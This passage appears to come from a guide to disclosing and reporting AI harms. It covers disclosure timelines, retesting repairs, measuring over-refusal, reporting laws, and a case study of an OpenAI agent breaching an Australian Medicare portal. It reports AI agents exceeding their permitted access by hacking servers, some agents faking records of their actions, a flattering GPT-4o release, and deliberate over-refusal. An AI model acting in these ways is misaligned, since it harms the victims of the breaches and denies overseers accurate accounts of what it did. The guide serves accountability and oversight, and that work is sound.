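| 0 | Sends the report and proposes publication on day 90 |
| 5 | If nobody has acknowledged it, sends it again through a second channel |
| 15 | If there is still no reply, asks a coordinator to contact the company, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University |
| 30 | Asks whether staff have reproduced the flaw, what they will change and when |
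| 75 | Retests, then sends the company a draft to check for factual errors |
| 90 | Publishes, or allows one extension of 14 days if a repair is close |
| 120 | Publishes any remaining details that could have helped an attacker, if the repair has worked |

If people are already being hurt, a week is a better limit than 90 days. A finding like Ladle's gives attackers nothing to use, so the reporter could publish sooner, though the company may still catch a mistake if it sees the draft first.

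A reporter whose finding is rejected should ask for the reason. If staff couldn't reproduce it, the reporter can send fresh transcripts and ask someone else to run the test from another account. If staff call the behaviour harmless, a statement from an affected person may help more than more transcripts. If the company calls the finding out of scope, it has given no reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company publish a flaw it has found in a vendor's software when the two have a "material difference in views around severity", and outside researchers can fairly claim the same freedom. Anthropic generally defers to the software's maintainer on severity, unless it has evidence such as an active attack.

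If a company asks for indefinite secrecy, the reporter can first offer to withhold the working prompt and publish only the rate, the dates and the kind of harm, much as Project Zero names a product before it explains the bug. If the company refuses, the reporter has to weigh the public's interest against the loss of legal protection, because publishing without Anthropic's written notice could forfeit its promise not to sue. Anyone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement needs to consult a lawyer before going further. Nobody should ask for money in exchange for silence, because doing so may be a crime.

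### Checking the repair

A company can make the reported examples disappear without fixing much. It might filter the word "mousse" or train the model on the 50 requests it received. The tester therefore needs new requests, just as hard as the old ones, to check the repair.

One way to get requests the developer hasn't seen is to write 100 before the first test, pick 50 at random to run and report, and keep the other 50 for testing the repair. The tester shouldn't type the second 50 into the chatbot before the repair, because the developer could find them in its logs. Since the split is random, a large difference between the results for the two sets is unlikely to come from the wording of the requests.

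Suppose Ladle's developer announces a repair and the 50 unused requests produce 3 failures, where the first set produced 14. The failure rate has fallen from 28 to 6 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 7 to 36 percentage points. The repair has probably helped, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. If the retest had produced 9 failures, chance could easily explain the difference, and the tester would need more requests before drawing a conclusion. If the old requests all pass and the new ones still fail at the old rate, the developer has probably fixed only the reported examples and not the underlying flaw.

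Developers sometimes release a change to some users first, so a second person should repeat the test from a different account. The retest should cover the website and the programming interface. The flaw can return when the developer replaces the model, and rerunning the requests after each major release takes little effort.

The tester should also look for new faults. A badly repaired Ladle might refuse to discuss gelatine with anyone, including a meat-eater who wants to make panna cotta. To detect this *over-refusal*, the tester needs to run a set of ordinary requests that the chatbot ought to answer, both before and after the repair. If refusals rise from 1 in 50 to 9 in 50, the developer has replaced the original fault with a new one.

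Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, including legitimate work, to make misuse harder. Vetted professionals can apply for versions that block less. A developer may reasonably accept refusals of legitimate requests about cyberattacks but not about desserts. It can't make that choice well unless someone has counted the refusals.

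### Face analysis before and after companies were named

The best-known retest of commercial AI concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The original audit, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six African and European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers gave the companies the results before publishing them with the companies' names.

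Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
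| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit improved by far more than chance could explain, and they improved most for the group the audit had shown they were failing. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were about as bad in 2018 as the named companies had been a year earlier. If the whole industry had been getting better, these two should have improved as well.

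But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. A stronger design would have tested all five at the start and named some of them at random, though the researchers would then have had to keep quiet about known faults in two products. The named companies also received their results privately before publication, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being told from the effect of being embarrassed. The audit very likely hastened the repairs, but we can't tell from the figures how much of the fall it caused.

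The follow-up reused the same photographs, so it is unclear whether the companies had improved their software in general or tuned it to a known test. Testing with new faces would have helped to answer this. IBM's software halved its error rate for darker-skinned women but still misclassified one in six of them.

### What usually happens after a harm becomes public

Most AI harms don't lead to a repair that anyone measures. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. They developed a list of response types from 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo to look for each type in all 1,060.

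| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible, including denials | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| Change in law or company policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

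Companies were more than four times as likely to issue a statement as to change the system. The people harmed appeared mainly as complainants and plaintiffs, and had little say in what happened next. When they received money, the amount usually depended on a company's discretion or on negotiations between lawyers.

The true rate of repair is probably higher than 11 per cent, since companies often change a model without announcing it and journalists stop covering the incident. The smallest figures are the least reliable. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of the responses they checked, and if it had wrongly recorded a withdrawal in 2 per cent of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 47 withdrawals would be errors. The gap between how often companies talk and how often they compensate is too wide for such errors to explain.

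Someone reporting a flaw can ask for more than a change to the model. If Ladle's developer fixes the recipes, the old ones that people saved will still contain gelatine. The reporter could ask the company to search its logs for the affected conversations and tell those users. This takes little effort but is easy to forget once the new version passes its tests.

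## Taking findings to regulators, incident databases and the public

Fixing an AI system does not help people it has already harmed, and some developers never fix the problem. In either case, the person who found the harm may need to go to a regulator, a court or a journalist. These differ greatly in what they can force a company to do, and people can lose months by starting with the wrong one.

### Choosing a channel

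| Problem | Where to start | What it can compel | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing danger to someone's life | Emergency services, then the developer on the same day, then a government incident channel | Police can protect a person; California can't yet order a developer to shut a model down | Minutes or hours for emergency services; no guaranteed reply from an incident channel |
| Past injury | A lawyer, then a civil court | Internal documents, testimony under oath, compensation | Usually more than a year; the time limit for suing is often two or three years, sometimes less |
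| Discrimination | An equality or civil rights agency, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) for jobs | The employer's records; in court, compensation and changes to its practices | Often ten months or more; US workers usually have 180 or 300 days to file |
| A company's broken promise | A consumer-protection body | Documents, refunds, an order to stop making the claim | Months or years, often with no personal reply |
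| A flaw shared by many systems | Each developer, and a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center; then an incident database | Nothing | The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report |

Few complaints about AI have reached a final outcome, so these times come mainly from the bodies' own rules and from similar cases. A complaint to a regulator usually doesn't extend the time limit for a lawsuit, so an injured person should see a lawyer early even if they hope a regulator will act.

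A finding that looks like discrimination may not be covered by discrimination law. The pharmacist who shows that a chatbot gives cleaners fewer drug warnings than nurses probably has no discrimination case, because most discrimination laws cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, not occupation. If the company advertises that everyone gets the same safety advice, a consumer-protection body is the better choice.

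Even a strong discrimination case can be slow. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. A judge did not let other applicants over 40 join the age claim until May 2025. Federal help with such cases has also shrunk. In September 2025, the EEOC said it would close complaints based only on a practice's unequal effect, which is the usual complaint about an algorithm.

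### Reporting duties in the United States

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the US has no general rule requiring developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Existing duties depend on particular consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that catches its model deceiving testers may have no duty under either rule to tell anyone. A federal bill would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it has not become law.

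Three states have gone further for developers of the most advanced models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developer must report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
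| If lives are in immediate danger | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Members of the public | May report | May report | May report |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the other two states.

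All these duties depend on the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which is nearly the same in the three states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage).
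- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after California's law took effect, and the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured. The law's fourth category of reportable incident comes closest, because some of the agents faked records of their actions, but a developer can easily argue that a few crude fakes did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

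#### What happens to a report from the public

Anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider often can't know.

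The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, make the same distinction. A member of the public should therefore begin a report with the category of incident and the facts that show it applies, because a busy official may read no further.

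California has not published on the portal's page how many reports it has received, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so the totals would leave out any report from the public that nobody had opened. Anyone who wants to warn other users about a danger needs to use another channel as well.

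New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York requires every frontier developer to report, but these fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Private individuals can't sue under New York's law when a developer fails to report.

#### Proposals to lower the threshold

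California passed its law partly to gather evidence for future policy, according to the Carnegie report. The law gathers little evidence when its definition of an incident leaves out the year's best-known AI break-in. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

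On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are not yet law. Wider reporting would probably do more good at first than the shutdown power, because officials can't order a shutdown over an incident they haven't heard about.

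### Complaints and incident reports in the European Union

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. They don't need to have suffered harm. The complaint goes to a *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that checks whether products on sale obey the rules. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give the complainant a decision.

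EU data-protection law gives complainants stronger rights. When someone complains about misuse of their personal data, the data-protection authority must tell them about progress or the outcome within three months, and they can go to court if it doesn't. A user whose chatbot revealed their medical history to a stranger should therefore start with that authority.

Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. It mainly helps people who learned of the breach through their work, while anyone can use Article 85.

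A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed who handles many complaints. The European AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A complaint about ChatGPT should therefore go to the AI Office, and one about a small firm's recruitment tool usually to a national authority.

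The amendment also added grounds for complaint. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). A woman whose photograph Grok edited in January to remove her clothes would have struggled to name a breach of the AI Act, but she could cite this ban if the same thing happened now.

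#### Serious incidents

The EU defines a serious incident far more broadly than California does. Its definition includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report depends on who made the system.

Since August 2025, EU law has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

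Article 73 separately requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring and education, to report serious incidents to regulators. The European Commission drafted guidance for these providers in September 2025 (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). But the Omnibus has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until the rules apply, a job applicant who suspects a biased algorithm would usually do better to complain to an equality body or a data-protection authority.

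### Consumer-protection bodies

Merken and Scarcella note that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is or conceals known weaknesses. The FTC adds individual complaints to a database that law enforcement agencies search for patterns, but it doesn't settle them. A complaint should therefore include the company's promise word for word, where and when it appeared, and the transcripts that contradict it.

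The results can be substantial but late. In 2025 the FTC ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to an FTC order barring it from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020.

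State attorneys general also accept consumer complaints. The tester of the invented recipe chatbot lives in the UK, where the usual first step is to contact Citizens Advice, which passes reports to local Trading Standards officers. The promise on Ladle's help page makes the complaint much stronger than it would be if it were only about the gelatine.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

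Incident databases have no enforcement power, but they keep a searchable public record. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and modeled it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a link to a news story or another public account. Human editors decide whether it fits the database's definition of an alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, then group accounts of the same event under one number. They don't investigate whether the allegation is true.

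The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software. It scans news from around the world, uses AI models to pick out articles about actual or potential harm, and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. The software covers many more stories than a few editors could read, but it can count one event as two or treat a commentary as a new incident.

Researchers use incident databases to classify the ways AI fails, and developers can use them as a list of things to test. Stanford's yearly AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents in 2024, up 56 per cent on 2023. It is unclear how much of that rise was extra harm, because more people were using AI, more journalists were covering it, and more readers knew where to submit a story.

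Press coverage also skews which harms these collections include. A famous chatbot that gives an absurd answer makes a better story than a benefits system that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims, even if the benefits system does far more damage. Harms in countries with few technology reporters are easier to miss. Neither collection records how many people use each product, so a company with twenty entries may have a safer product than a company with two.

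Incident databases are more useful for finding similar cases than for counting them. A regulator may take a single complaint more seriously if earlier entries describe the same failure, and the news stories behind an entry may name a lawyer or campaign group that already knows the subject. Someone whose experience has had no coverage will usually need to publish an account of it, with identifying details removed, before submitting it to a database.

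### Publishing through journalists, papers and courts

#### Journalists

Journalists need to confirm a story without relying on the person who brought it, and they can use the same checks as anyone who receives an anonymous report. A source can help by explaining what each document proves and where the evidence has gaps, because one overstated claim can discredit an otherwise sound story. Before saying anything important, sources should also agree with the journalist on how they may be identified.

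A fair journalist then gives the company a *right of reply*, which means putting each specific allegation to it and allowing reasonable time for an answer. This often improves the story. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Before the article appeared, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

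A request for comment also alerts the company that someone has talked. Before the journalist sends the request, sources should save their evidence and check that the questions don't reveal the source's identity.

#### Research papers

A paper has room for the method, the failed attempts and the margin of error, which news stories usually leave out. Researchers can post one online within days, but peer review takes months and doesn't normally include rerunning the tests.

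In 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, with enough detail for others to check the finding. If a flaw can't be fixed, or a method would help someone make a weapon, researchers can instead give the full method to a second team under an agreement and publish that team's confirmation. This gives readers more evidence than the researchers' word without giving attackers usable details.

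#### Courts

Filing a lawsuit usually puts its allegations on the public record the same day. Journalists can generally report them with some protection from defamation claims, but the complaint proves only that someone has made the accusation. Stronger evidence comes later, if a judge makes the company hand over internal documents.

Much of that evidence never becomes public. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her teenage son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but outsiders may never learn what the company knew. People who want the facts made public as well as compensation should tell their lawyer at the start, because companies often pay for confidentiality when they settle.

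### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament.

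*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

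Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The released documents let us divide the delay into stages.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's first email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
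| From that email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI had documented the breach *by* 12 August and may have done so earlier.

#### Would any reporting duty have helped?

If a rule's deadline had started on 12 August, this is the latest date on which someone would have had to receive a report:

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Latest date | Who would have heard |
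|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | No; nobody died or suffered an injury, and no catastrophe followed | 27 August | California |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Not yet in force, and probably not covered anyway | 15 August | The two states |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, since the victim was outside the EU | 17 August | The AI Office |
| A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours (hypothetical) | Yes | 15 August | Services Australia |

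No existing rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California and New York allow officials to pass reports on, but don't require them to alert a foreign victim. Ordinary data-breach laws would not have helped much either, because they generally apply when a breach exposes personal data, and OpenAI had found no sign of that.

A duty to tell the victim directly would have saved at least 26 days. It would also be easy to justify, because the weakness was in Services Australia's server, and any hacker who found it could have used it while the agency did not know about it. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could include such a duty, though enforcing it against a company abroad may be difficult.

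A reporting deadline could not have shortened the longest stage, which was the time before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Closer monitoring of what its agents did on other people's computers might have caught the breach in June. Legislators who want earlier warnings should therefore require monitoring as well as reporting, because otherwise companies could delay the deadline by not looking for breaches.

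Outsiders had little chance to help, since the agent was not a public product. The agency it had failed to break into might have noticed the attempt, and a warning from that agency could have led Services Australia to check its own logs. An OpenAI employee could have told the Australian government in August, but none of the US whistleblower laws compared earlier clearly protects a report to a foreign government.

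Australia was partly responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. A company that has broken into a government system should phone the national cyber security agency as well as email it, and a government should publish one emergency contact for such calls.

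### Publishing early or waiting

The case for early publication is that it pressures companies and lets people protect themselves. Within days of a public outcry, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, while Services Australia went 83 days without the warning it needed. AI tools also make flaws less likely to stay secret.

Those who favour waiting reply that publication can't be undone. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare breach on 12 August, with details, it would have told hackers about an unfixed vulnerability in a government server. An early report is also more likely to be wrong, and a false alarm about a medical chatbot could lead people to ignore its good advice. Waiting gives a second person time to repeat the test and the developer time to fix the flaw.

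Both arguments are sound, but they often apply to different audiences. Keeping a weakness from attackers is a good reason to delay telling the public, but almost never a reason to delay telling the victim. OpenAI could have told Services Australia privately in August and waited to announce it publicly until the agency had secured its server.

When to announce a finding publicly depends largely on who can act on it. A pharmacist who finds that a chatbot misses drug warnings should publish as soon as someone has checked the results, because users can immediately stop relying on it for drug advice. Only the developer can repair a flaw that lets strangers read private chats, so the person who finds it should hold off publishing until a set deadline. If the flaw is already hurting people, it is usually better to publish a short warning without the technical details than to say nothing.

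Officials and companies may also want more time for their own benefit. The released Australian messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Some preparation is useful, such as setting up a phone line for worried patients, but avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for delay. A reporter told to expect a delay should ask what work remains and when it will be finished, and agree to a new date only if the answer is specific.
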